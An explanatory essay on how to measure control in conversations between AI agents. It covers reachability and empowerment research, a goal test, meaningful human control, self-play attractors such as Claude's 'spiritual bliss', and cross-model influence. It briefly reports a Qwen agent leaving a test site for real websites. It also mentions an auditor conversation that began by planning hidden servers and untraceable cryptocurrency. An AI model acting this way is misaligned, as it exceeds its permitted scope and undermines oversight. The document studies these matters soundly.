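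## When does influence over a conversation amount to control?

If the line "give nothing away" led the factory's agent to tell a lie the factory would have forbidden, then the factory influenced its agent's messages but did not control them.

In his 1984 book *Elbow Room*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control roughly this way: A controls B if A can put B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. This requires A to want something and to be able to choose among B's possible states. Dennett's *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019) also distinguishes controlling something from causing it. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but can't correct its path after firing, whereas the pilot of a radio-controlled plane can see it drift and bring it back.

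In the chairs example, both sides would accept any date from 14 to 20 March. The shop's agent would control the date only if it could get the 14th when it wanted the 14th, and the 19th when it wanted the 19th (because the storeroom was full, say). Getting the 14th every time wouldn't be enough, since the factory's agent might agree to the 14th whatever the shop's agent wanted.

The fixed concession rule determines every reply of a factory agent that copies it, but it doesn't control anything in this sense, because it has no aim and would make the same offers whatever the shop needed. The person who chose the rule's numbers is a better candidate for the controller.

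A weakness of Dennett's definition is that it depends on what counts as a normal state. If the factory's agent will only ever agree to the 18th, its normal range contains only that date, so anyone who wants the 18th counts as controlling the agent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that aren't a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and an honest lottery winner didn't control the draw, because the win was luck. How reliable is reliable enough depends on the context.

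Chin and colleagues treat goals functionally, so an AI system that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way can have goals, just as a company can want profit without being conscious. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) says that in a genuine action, the person wouldn't have acted without the intention, and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances, which makes the intention a "control variable" for the outcome. For the shop's agent, the obvious candidate is the aim in its prompt. If we replace "get the 14th" with "get the 17th" and the agreed date changes to match across different openings, the aim is a control variable for the date.

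Chin and colleagues argue that somebody has control over a system, even if imperfect, when they can watch it and intervene so that it reliably ends up where they want. This seems right, since otherwise we would have no word for the difference between a negotiating agent that can get its target date and one that can't. A sceptic could object that no agent ever controls another, because the other agent's own model generates every reply. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold a similar view about social systems, which they think outsiders can disturb but never command. Chin and colleagues answer that the disagreement is partly about framing.

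### Which outcomes can a speaker reach?

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems, distinguishes what someone could make a system do from what they actually make it do. An outcome is reachable from a starting point if some sequence of inputs would produce it. A system is controllable over a set of outcomes if every outcome in the set is reachable from every starting point.

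Suppose the shop's agent can get 17 March however the factory opens the conversation, but can get the 14th only if the factory opens by mentioning spare staff. The 14th is then reachable from that opening, but the shop's agent can't guarantee it.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied these ideas to single words. They took passages from Wikipedia and searched automatically for a short prompt that, placed in front of a passage, made a chosen token the model's most likely next one. With prompts of up to ten tokens, they could reach the token that came next in the original passage at least 97% of the time, and any of the 75 tokens the model had rated most likely at least 85% of the time. Prompts of up to four tokens could make even some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

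The models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, are now very old. The result also applies better to an operator than to a partner in conversation, since the prompt came first, as a system prompt does. And even if a prompt that works exists, a negotiator might not be able to find it, because the shop's agent gets only one conversation with the factory's agent and no trial runs.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, extended the approach to whole dialogues. If x₀ is the opening of a dialogue, its reachable set is

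R(x₀) = {y : some sequence of inputs takes the dialogue from x₀ to y},

where y is something measurable about the model's reply, such as its length. The controllable set contains the outcomes that belong to R(x₀) for every opening. Because one odd opening could empty that set, Cheng and colleagues also use a weaker version, which includes any outcome reachable from, say, 90% of openings.

In the main experiment, a simulated user asked a model for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, and another model scored the story. If the score differed from the requested one, the user replied with both scores and said whether the story was too formal or too informal. Conversations lasted five turns, and the experiment tested three small models. When the first request contained no examples, none of the models was fully controllable, although the range of formality they could reach grew over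 the conversation. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

"Fully controllable" here means only that some request leads to each level of formality, within a tolerance of 0.1. A request for 0.3 may still produce a different level. Gemma and Qwen both covered the full range, but Qwen followed the actual requests more closely, with a median error of 0.09. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter version missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking at random. A speaker facing such a model could in principle get any outcome, but would first have to learn which request produces which result. Control in Dennett's sense requires both a controllable system and someone who knows how to steer it.

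These figures come from cooperative models that had no reason to resist the user's request for a formality score. A partner with its own aims would probably be harder to steer. Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees hold only for the inputs, openings and measurements they chose. Results varied a lot between tasks. Gemma, for instance, was almost perfect when asked for a string of a certain length.

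Their method does give a useful estimate of how many conversations a test needs. To find every outcome that occurs with probability at least p, with a chance of at most δ of missing any, the number of conversations from one opening must be at least

m = log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

where N is the number of possible outcomes (m must also be at least N). The talk about the chairs has eight, the seven dates from 14 to 20 March and no deal. With p at 10% and δ at 5%, m comes to 49. Fifteen repeats, the number that Liang and Xu ran per condition, could easily miss a date that the shop's agent is able to get. Covering many different openings as well would take thousands of conversations.

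### Feedback and resistance

Surprisingly, the models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment overshot. When the user told a model that a story was too formal, the model often wrote one that was far too informal, even though the user had given both the target and the score. So a conversation can include plenty of feedback and still not settle on the target.

Chin and colleagues break a control loop into sensing, deciding and intervening. The shop's agent senses by reading the factory's reply, decides what the reply means for its target, and intervenes by sending the next message. An agent loses control if it fails at any of the three. The fixed concession rule doesn't sense anything. An agent that misreads "we could look at the 16th" as a firm offer fails at sensing too, and one that reads it correctly but can't work out what to say next fails at deciding.

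The loop also has to cope with disturbances, events that push the outcome away from the target. Chin and colleagues borrow the idea of requisite variety from cybernetics, which says that a system needs enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in its way. Suppose the factory's agent might plead overtime costs, report a timber shortage or propose to split the delivery. If the shop's agent can only repeat its date, it may succeed against the first and fail against the other two. In a negotiation, most disturbances come from a partner that can invent new ones, so a dialogue is harder to control than the room temperature a thermostat regulates. Chin and colleagues leave situations with several strategic parties to later work, which is a gap in the theory.

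### Steering power in bits

Reachable sets list outcomes. Empowerment condenses them into one number, the most information that an agent's actions could carry about what happens later:

empowerment = max I(A; S′),

where A is the agent's action, S′ is a later state, and the maximum is over how often the agent uses each action.

Suppose the shop's agent can open with one of four dates, and the opening settles the final date in one of three ways.

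| Shop's opening | Responsive factory | Partly responsive factory | Unresponsive factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 14 March | 15 March | 18 March |
| 12 March | 16 March | 15 March | 18 March |
| 15 March | 18 March | 19 March | 18 March |
| 18 March | 20 March | 19 March | 18 March |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

With the responsive factory, the four openings lead to four different dates, so the shop has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With the partly responsive factory, they lead to only two dates, so the shop has 1 bit. With the unresponsive factory, nothing the shop's agent says changes the date, so the shop has 0 bits.

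Nobody can list all the messages in a real conversation, so *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* introduces a method called EELMA that works from transcripts. It estimates a version called effective empowerment:

E = average over states s of I(A; S* | s),

where S* is a state some random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. Effective empowerment uses the actions that the agent really takes and has no maximum in it. If the shop's agent always opens with 10 March, its opening scores 0 bits even with the responsive factory, because it never uses the power it has.

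EELMA first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation end up close together. It then trains one network to score how well a present situation matches the later one that really followed it, compared with later situations from other transcripts. A second score also takes the agent's action into account. The estimate is the average of

(score with the action) − (score without it).

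If knowing the action makes the future much easier to pick out, the action probably mattered.

The researchers tested EELMA on two puzzles where they could calculate the true values directly. An agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid containing boxes in one, and moved disks between three rods in the other. EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values (1 would mean identical rankings). When the same position could be described in different words, EELMA was also much more accurate than simple counting, with a typical error on the grid of 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for counting. The score depends on the agent's skill as well as its surroundings. On a smaller grid, removing the instruction to reason before acting cut the score from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

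Empowerment is less consistently linked to success. On WebArena, a test in which agents use websites, empowerment had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward in three areas and no clear relationship in the fourth, online shopping. The high correlations should be read with some caution because they come from only four models. With all four areas pooled, the correlation was only 0.39. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, the pooled correlation was 0.71.

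A model's actions can strongly affect what happens next without helping it succeed. On one set of WebArena tasks, a Qwen model left the test site for real websites in 40% of its attempts. This gave it many different possible futures and a high score, but it did badly at the tasks. In the retail part of τ-bench, weaker models scored higher than stronger ones because they made up invalid tool calls and got a variety of error messages back.

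Empowerment falls short of control for two further reasons. First, it doesn't measure whether the agent knows which action leads to which outcome. If we shuffled the dates in the first column of results above, so that opening with 10 March led to 20 March and opening with 18 March led to the 14th, the shop would still have 2 bits of empowerment. But an agent that opened with 10 March to get an early date would get the latest one. Second, empowerment doesn't reflect which outcomes are available. A choice between the 14th and the 20th gives the shop 1 bit, as does a choice between the 18th and the 19th, although the first choice matters far more to the shop.

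Another limitation, according to the EELMA paper, is that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. This matters especially for dialogue, because exerting that influence is most of what a negotiator does. We could still calculate a score by treating the partner's replies as the future states, but the paper doesn't test that.

### A goal test

We can test for control more directly by giving an agent a target and seeing whether the agent reaches it. The figures in the following example are invented.

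A program draws 15, 17 or 19 March at random. In half of the conversations, it adds a line to the shop agent's prompt saying that only this date counts as success. In the other half, it draws the date but leaves the prompt unchanged. Everything else stays the same, including the varied set of opening messages.

| Date drawn | Ends on that date if the agent isn't told | Ends on that date if the agent is told |
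|---|---|---|
| 15 March | 10% | 40% |
| 17 March | 50% | 90% |
| 19 March | 15% | 65% |
| Average | 25% | 65% |

Someone who tested only the 17th would see a 90% success rate, but half of all conversations end on the 17th anyway. Drawing the target at random guards against this, because it stops the agent from getting credit for a date that the two models tend towards by habit. We can correct for it with

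G = (h − b) / (1 − b),

where h is the success rate with the aim and b is the rate without it. G is 0 if the aim makes no difference and 1 if the agent always succeeds. Here it is 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53, so the shop's agent has partial control. It is much better at getting the 19th than the 15th, which a single score would hide.

So far, the factory's agent has had no target of its own. Next, the program also draws a date for it, always different from the other agent's.

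| Who knows their target | Ends on the shop's target | Ends on the factory's target |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 25% | 25% |
| Only the shop's agent | 65% | Not tested |
| Only the factory's agent | Not tested | 75% |
| Both agents | 20% | 60% |

The shop's agent now gets its date less often than if it had never been told to try. It could steer a partner with no preferred date, but not one that resisted. The factory agent's success rate falls only from 75% to 60%, so it has most, but not all, of the control in this pairing.

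Suppose instead that the two agents always split the difference, so that targets of 15 and 19 March lead to the 17th. Both targets then affect the date, but neither agent gets the date it wants. If the same two agents reliably reach any date when we give it to both as a target, they control the date together and neither controls it alone. It's also possible that the targets make no difference and the agents always settle on the same date. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it. Similarly, showing that the shop's agent has no control doesn't show that the factory's agent has any.

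With 50 conversations in a cell, a rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so small differences between agents would be hard to detect. The test also measures only what an agent can do when somebody gives it a target. An agent that could have got 14 March may still have settled for the 18th in the original conversation because nobody told it that the date mattered.

### Control from outside the conversation

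In the goal test, the agent pursues a target that someone else chose. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve that goal, though the two can overlap. By that distinction, a high score mostly shows that the shop can control the date through its agent. The researcher tsvibt (2022) describes this as a line of control, in which X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. The line can break at either link, because the agent may ignore the target or may pursue it and fail.

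Anyone who can rewrite both system prompts therefore has more control than either agent. A marketplace that runs the surrounding program could tell both agents to agree on the 16th, and they probably would. Neither agent's score on the goal test would reveal the marketplace's control, because the test assumes that the prompts stay as the experimenter wrote them.

A person who can only stop the program has much less control. They can allow a deal or prevent it, which gives them at most 1 bit of control, but they can't choose the date.

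But if the marketplace can also restart the conversation, it can control the date without influencing any message. Suppose 15 March comes up by chance in 10% of conversations. If the marketplace runs the conversation 22 times, there is about a 90% chance that at least one run settles on the 15th, and the marketplace can keep that one and delete the rest. The surviving transcript wouldn't show this, and neither would reruns of the kind that trace a false claim to an instruction, so an investigator would need the program's logs.

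Designers can choose where to put this sort of power. *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?* (Caldeira and Banerjee, 2025) compared one central coordinator, rules inside each agent, and a mixture of the two, using agents that answered open-ended questions together. Putting the rules inside each agent made the agents' reasoning easier to follow but slowed them down with extra checks and retries. The other two designs gave answers of similar quality and ran much faster. Those agents all worked on a shared task, whereas the shop and the factory are separate companies, and each would have to trust a central coordinator not to favour the other.

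Chin and colleagues also emphasise that control comes at different levels. The shop's manager may control whether the shop ever accepts a date after the 20th, while the factory's agent controls which earlier date they agree on, and the marketplace controls whether the conversation happens. Who controls the dialogue therefore depends on which of these outcomes we mean.

### When is a person in control?

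The shop can be responsible for its agent even if nobody there can pick the exact date. A different tradition, which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, requires "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for it, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so its behaviour would change to match if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that appeared to tell wolves from huskies in photographs but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

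The shop's agent could be right for the wrong reason in the same way. The shop needs the chairs by 20 March because its new branch opens then. If the agent accepts the 18th because it tends to agree to dates in the middle of the range, it gets an acceptable result without tracking the reason. We could find out by telling it that the opening has moved to 16 March and seeing whether it still accepts the 18th. (Delivery dates are a commercial matter, so this stretches an account of moral reasons somewhat. A promise not to make the factory's staff work nights would fit it better.)

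Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Being present isn't enough, because someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on can affect the outcome but has neither the information nor the options to control it. A person also needn't be there at the time, so an agent at L5 on the user-role scale, with a human-intervention rate of zero, could still be under meaningful human control if it responds to the right reasons and somebody understands it well enough to answer for it.

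Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail even when nobody means any harm. The programmers of a weapon may know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for using it. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody has both the understanding and the responsibility. The same gap could arise with the chairs. The model's developer may know that the model gives way when a partner repeats a demand, but has nothing to do with the chair deal. The factory's manager is responsible for the deal and believes that the agent will hold firm.

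This account works less well for the dialogue as a whole. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to belong to various people, including designers and lawmakers, and accept that deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral question. In a negotiation, the two sides' reasons conflict. The shop's agent may track the shop's reasons perfectly while the factory's agent tracks the factory's, and together they may settle on a date that neither manager would have chosen. Each agent is then under meaningful human control, but nobody controls the date by Dennett's definition.

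People can improve their control by changing the surroundings instead of the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. The shop could similarly have the program block any acceptance of a date after 20 March, which would work even if the agent is bad at recognising when to consult the manager. But a check that looks only for a late date would let through the offer of 150 chairs on 18 March and the other 50 "as soon as possible", so whoever writes the check would need to think of split deliveries.

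## Where does a conversation between two copies of one model go?

The agents in the shop and the factory each have a goal. Researchers have also let two copies of one model talk with no deal to reach and hardly any instructions. The copies could discuss anything, yet their conversations often end up much alike. Researchers call this an attractor, a pattern that conversations settle into from many different starting points.

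### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Anthropic described the best-known attractor in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. The company connected two copies of the model and gave them openings such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and used spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank messages.

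The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of the 30-turn conversations that Anthropic analysed, about 96 times per conversation on average. "Eternal" appeared in all but one. Emojis were much less evenly spread. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis, around nine tenths of all the spirals in the set.

Ko and Geiping write that more than 90% of Claude's conversations with itself went through every stage. This seems to misread Anthropic's report, which gives the 90–100% figure for conversations that discussed consciousness and says only that "most" conversations reached cosmic unity.

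The pattern was weaker in automated safety tests, where Claude had a task or a role. It entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. One of these conversations began with a plan for hidden servers and untraceable cryptocurrency and ended with lines about a gateless gate. The comparison is rough because Claude's partner in these tests was an auditor trying to provoke bad behaviour.

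### Later versions and other companies' models

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that spiritual statements were rare, with no clear change between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. But this result comes from simulated conversations with an auditing agent, mostly about extreme scenarios such as acquiring nuclear weapons, so we can infer little from it about what two copies of Opus 4.1 do when left to talk.

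The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a better comparison. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of the relevant part, Anthropic ran 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. The percentages below are approximate.

| Model | Most common topic | Notable ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | Not given |
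| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness (35%) | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not given | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | Single emojis (65%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether their words are a performance (46%) | Single emojis (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not given | Single emojis (66%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |

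The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 models onwards, so it wasn't a permanent feature of Claude or of language models in general. Most conversations between the newer models still ended in some kind of loop.

The 35% for Opus 4 seems hard to reconcile with the earlier 90–100%. The most likely explanation is that the later analysis assigned each conversation one main topic, whereas the earlier one counted every conversation in which consciousness came up. An attractor's apparent strength can depend heavily on how researchers count conversations.

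Conversations between copies of other companies' models end differently. In a forum experiment in early 2026, various models each talked to a copy of themselves for 30 turns, starting from five open-ended prompts. Copies of GPT-5.2 started designing systems and writing rules for them, while copies of Grok 4.1 Fast began producing strings of invented words. Each model's five conversations ended in roughly the same way, but five are too few to tell how often a model ends that way.

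### Twenty debates per model

Ko and Geiping tested more systematically whether each model has its own end point. In their self-play debates, copies of a model argued opposite sides of 20 controversial topics. An embedding model then turned every reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar replies had similar lists. They subtracted the average for all replies on the same topic from each list, which let them compare the ends of debates on different topics.

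The debates started in a shared region of this space and moved apart as they went on, with each model heading for a region of its own. To measure how separate these regions were, Ko and Geiping took the final replies as end points and calculated a basin separation score for each model A:

S(A) = d²(A,B) / W(A).

W(A) is the average squared distance of A's end points from their centre. d²(A,B) is the average squared distance between A's end points and those of B, the nearest other model. The score was above 1 for all eight models, ranging from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping conclude that each model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour's.

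However, a score above 1 is almost guaranteed. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance D² between their centres. The score is therefore

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A),

which can never be less than 1. Suppose each end point were a single number, and two models both ended half their debates at 0 and half at 2. Each has a spread of 1, and the average squared distance between the two sets is 2. The score is then 2, even though both models end up in exactly the same places.

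Four of the eight models scored below 2. Their regions may overlap, but a neighbour with tightly packed end points also lowers the score, so these scores don't establish whether the regions are separate. Checking how often an end point's nearest neighbour comes from the same model would be more informative. Ko and Geiping report other statistics, and the way the debates moved apart over time also supports their conclusion.

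The models still separated when both copies were neutral discussants, which suggests that arguing for assigned sides had not produced the pattern. Some debates were also repeated with three different random seeds, and they ended in similar regions. Both checks rely on comparing plots by eye.

The content of the debates provides better evidence. Another language model scored each turn from 0 to 1 on various traits. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, and the next highest model averaged about 0.12. Nemotron scored 0.84 for agreement and Grok 4.1 only 0.12, though both had the same debate instructions. Haiku's result matches Anthropic's finding that the conversation itself was Haiku's most common topic in open-ended talk. Two teams found the same habit in very different settings, which strongly suggests that it comes from the model.

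### How a small bias adds up

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers a simple explanation for the bliss pattern. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, open-minded and curious, which made it "kind of a hippie", slightly inclined to bring up consciousness and spirituality. When two copies answer each other, this tendency builds up.

Suppose we score the warmth of each message, and every reply keeps 90% of the warmth of the message before it and adds 1 point of its own. If the first message is neutral, the replies score 1, 1.9 and 2.7, and the scores eventually approach 10. Someone who tested only the first reply would find a bias of 1 point and could easily dismiss it.

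In general, if each reply keeps a share s of the previous score and adds an amount b, the conversation settles at

b / (1 − s),

as long as s is between 0 and 1. If s is above 1, the warmth keeps growing until something else limits it.

The effect depends on both speakers leaning the same way, as two copies would. If the second speaker subtracted 1 point each time instead of adding 1, the scores would eventually alternate between about half a point above neutral and half a point below.

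Opinions seem to settle as the conversation goes on. When Ko and Geiping had two neutral copies discuss a topic and asked them for their views after every turn, each model stabilised at its own level. On a scale from 1 to 5, Grok remained more supportive of the statement under discussion, while Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint of 3. Neither grew steadily more extreme, so if biases do add up in these discussions, they apparently reach a limit.

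### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured how strongly such a process makes texts converge. A model received a text written by a person and passed its own version to a fresh copy of itself, which did the same, for 50 steps. The experiment used six models and 20 starting texts, with five runs of each combination. The instruction was either to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Perez and colleagues tracked each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

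They then fitted a straight line to predict a text's final score from its starting score. The line's slope, s, is the fraction of the starting difference between two texts that remains at the end, and the strength of the attractor is 1 − s. For example, if one text starts 10 points above another and finishes only 2 points above it, the slope is 0.2 and the strength is 0.8.

The instruction "continue" produced the strongest attractors, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". These instructions differ in more than how much freedom they give the model, but a further experiment that varied only that freedom gave the same result. This would help explain why the bliss pattern was so common when Claude could talk about anything and less common when it had a task.

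The first step of a chain poorly predicted the later ones. When the models were asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

These strengths measure how little a chain's final text depends on its starting text, so a high strength doesn't prove that the texts converged. If the final texts were entirely random, the slope would be 0 and the strength would be 1. A straight line also allows for only one attractor. The positivity scores of two Llama models split into two peaks, and a single estimated position could easily fall between them, where few texts end up.

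A chain also differs from a dialogue because each copy saw only the latest text, whereas an agent in a conversation usually has the whole record. That record could keep the agents on their original topic or reinforce whatever habit they've developed.

### How loops sustain themselves

Some conversations end in plain repetition, which may happen even if the model has no bias towards any subject. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, it is likely to appear again, and each repetition makes the next more likely. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that repeated paraphrasing settled into a cycle between two versions of a text and explained this in a similar way.

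Maiti and colleagues saw something similar in the 35 conversations that fell into repetition. In one, the seed sentence was about train stations at night. A few turns later, a model was writing that it liked to go to the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office and so on. The other model received only that message, not the earlier conversation, so one repetitive message was enough to make it repeat itself too.

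The experiment paired two different models, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, so it wasn't self-play. Both are base models, trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants. Loops therefore don't require chat training or identical speakers. The limit of 50 tokens per message often cut sentences off in the middle, which may have contributed to the loops, and Maiti and colleagues suggest testing longer messages.

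Chat training seems to affect where conversations go. When Perez and colleagues compared base and chat versions of two models, the chat versions settled on shorter and more difficult texts. Chat training also made the texts converge more strongly in toxicity but less strongly in difficulty.

The forum experiment tested OLMo, an open model whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. At one early stage, all five conversations ended up alternating between two messages, repeated exactly. Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made the topics more varied. Late in the final stage, four out of five conversations became calm and meditative, though the released model had no typical ending. With so few conversations per stage, some of these differences could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that training changes how conversations end.

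### How much comes from the set-up?

The openings may have suggested some of the endings. The forum experiment used phrases such as "Go wherever feels right", which resemble the language of guided meditation, and Anthropic's openings were similar. One reader proposed an instruction that only described the test. When the experimenter told GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing, the copies still drifted into technical procedures. This is some evidence that the opening isn't the whole explanation, at least for GPT-5.2.

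The chat format could also matter, since each copy is usually the other's user. If training has taught the model to encourage users, the two copies will encourage each other.

Readers of the forum transcripts found two possible errors of this kind. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to know immediately that they were both AI systems, although the reported system prompt only told them to be helpful assistants. The experimenter may have used a different prompt by mistake. In another conversation, a copy wrote a label that Claude models associate with a person's turn, then said it had been human all along. It had probably mistaken the conversation for a document to complete. The experimenter saw this only once, so it shouldn't count as an attractor.

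Short runs cause a different problem, because the last message of a debate stopped after 20 turns may not show where the conversation would have settled. Ko and Geiping ran Claude Opus 4.5 for only ten turns because of the cost. In the forum experiment, a system prompt that banned GPT-5.2's usual system-building seemed to work at first, but by turn 22 the copies had produced a full branching decision procedure, so the ban might have appeared to work in a 20-turn test.

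Ko and Geiping found a similar pattern with a second embedding, so the choice of embedding matters less than it might have. But an embedding can reflect style as well as content. If one model always writes in bullet points and another in paragraphs, their end points could look separate even when they've reached the same conclusion.

A badly chosen question can create clusters too. *Mapping LLM attractor states* gave DeepSeek V3 1,000 existing conversations and asked after each one which part felt "most alive". The answers formed five clusters. A commenter pointed out that the wording of the question could have produced them and suggested asking a very different question to see if the same clusters appeared. The study also didn't have the model talk to itself, so the clusters can't show where such a conversation would go.

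### Is anyone steering?

Neither copy had a target, so the goal test from the chairs example doesn't apply directly. To control the conversation in Dennett's sense, a copy must want the ending and be able to bring it about. Some readers interpret these endings as showing the model's preferences, since there is no user to push the conversation elsewhere.

The evidence that Claude Opus 4 wanted the bliss ending is weak. When Anthropic showed the model the transcripts, it described them as joyous and concluded that such interactions should continue. But approving of an ending afterwards doesn't show that the model steered towards it, and it might have approved of many other endings too. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but hadn't reached the spiritual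 stage.

If the conversation returned to the same pattern after being disturbed, that wouldn't show that the two copies want to be there. A marble has no desires, yet it returns to the bottom of a bowl after every push. The transcript won't help much either once both copies send only the same emoji, because nothing in it varies.

A better test would set up a conversation in which the copies' habit of thanking each other could stop them from reaching the spiritual stage. Suppose the program ends the conversation as soon as either copy says thank you, and both copies know this. If they are aiming for the spiritual stage, they should avoid saying thank you until they reach it. If they are only following habits, they will probably thank each other and end the conversation early. They might also avoid saying thank you just to keep talking, so we would need to check whether the conversation then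 moved toward the spiritual stage or somewhere else.

Even if neither copy is pursuing a goal, people still influence the result. Anthropic's training gave the model its habits, the experimenters chose an opening that let those habits show, and the surrounding program kept the conversation going. But none of this amounts to control, because nobody seems to have chosen how the conversation would end. Anthropic said the pattern was unexpected and that it hadn't trained the model to produce it.

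Even if the shop and the factory used copies of the same model, their agents would be unlikely to end up in spiritual bliss, because the negotiations run by Liang and Xu lasted only about three rounds. The risk is greater for agents that keep talking after they've finished their work. Letting copies of Claude Opus 4 stop talking was usually enough to prevent spiritual bliss.

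## Which of two different models changes the other more?

Once we know where a model's conversations with itself tend to end, we can pair it with a different model and see how far it moves from there. Ko and Geiping did this with the same 20 topics and assigned sides they used in their self-play debates. They list 17 pairs drawn from seven models, with one pair, Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5, appearing in both orders. None of the seven is a current flagship, so the method matters more than the ranking of these models.

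### Four measures on a number line

Suppose we could place each model's last message in a debate on a number line. When each model debates a copy of itself, model A ends at 0 and model B ends at 10. When they debate each other, A ends at 2 and B ends at 4.

A model's partnerward pull is the fraction of the distance to its partner's self-play end point that it covers. A covered 2 of the 10 units, so its pull is 0.2. B covered 6, so its pull is 0.6. A negative pull means the model moved away from its partner.

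A's dominance over B is B's pull minus A's pull, which is 0.4 here. Contraction is the share of the original gap that has closed. The gap has shrunk from 10 to 2, so the contraction is 0.8.

In the experiment, each message is a list of 384 numbers, so it can also move sideways, off the line that joins the two self-play end points. If s is a model's self-play end point and m its end point in the mixed debate, A's pull is

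(m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²,

where the dot product picks out the part of A's movement that points towards B. Off-axis drift is the sideways part, divided by the original gap. If A ended 2 units along the line and 8 units to the side, its pull would still be 0.2 and its drift would be 0.8.

Two models can move towards each other along a line and still end up further apart, because drift in other directions can cancel the contraction. Suppose that A and B end at 2 and 4 along the line, but each has also drifted 8 units at right angles to the line and to the other's drift. The distance between them is then √(2² + 8² + 8²), or about 11.5, which is greater than before.

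### Which models moved most?

Ko and Geiping calculated each measure for each topic, then averaged the results. Mean contraction was 23.6%, so the models usually ended closer together but remained distinct. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano converged the most, with a contraction of 68%. Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart (−1.3%).

Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull (0.266) and GPT-4.1 nano the highest (0.665). The last column below isn't in the paper, but is derived from the pulls and dominance scores Ko and Geiping report.

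| Model | Partners | Its pull towards them | Their pull towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 5 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Gemini Flash | 5 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Nemotron | 5 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one pair, so its score may reflect GPT-4o mini as much as nano. Ko and Geiping call nano especially malleable, but the evidence for that is stronger for Nemotron, which has a pull of 0.59 across five partners.

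Haiku's largest leads were over Nemotron (0.538), GPT-4o mini (0.507) and Gemini Flash (0.484). Ko and Geiping say that Haiku dominates all its partners, but it led Qwen by only 0.042 (95% interval −0.089 to 0.180). Qwen led every other model it met, so it may be about as influential as Haiku.

Ko and Geiping emphasise that influence depends on the pair. Its size does, but its direction follows a consistent ranking: Haiku, Qwen, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash, Grok and Nemotron. Each model led every model below it, although Grok's lead over Nemotron was tiny.

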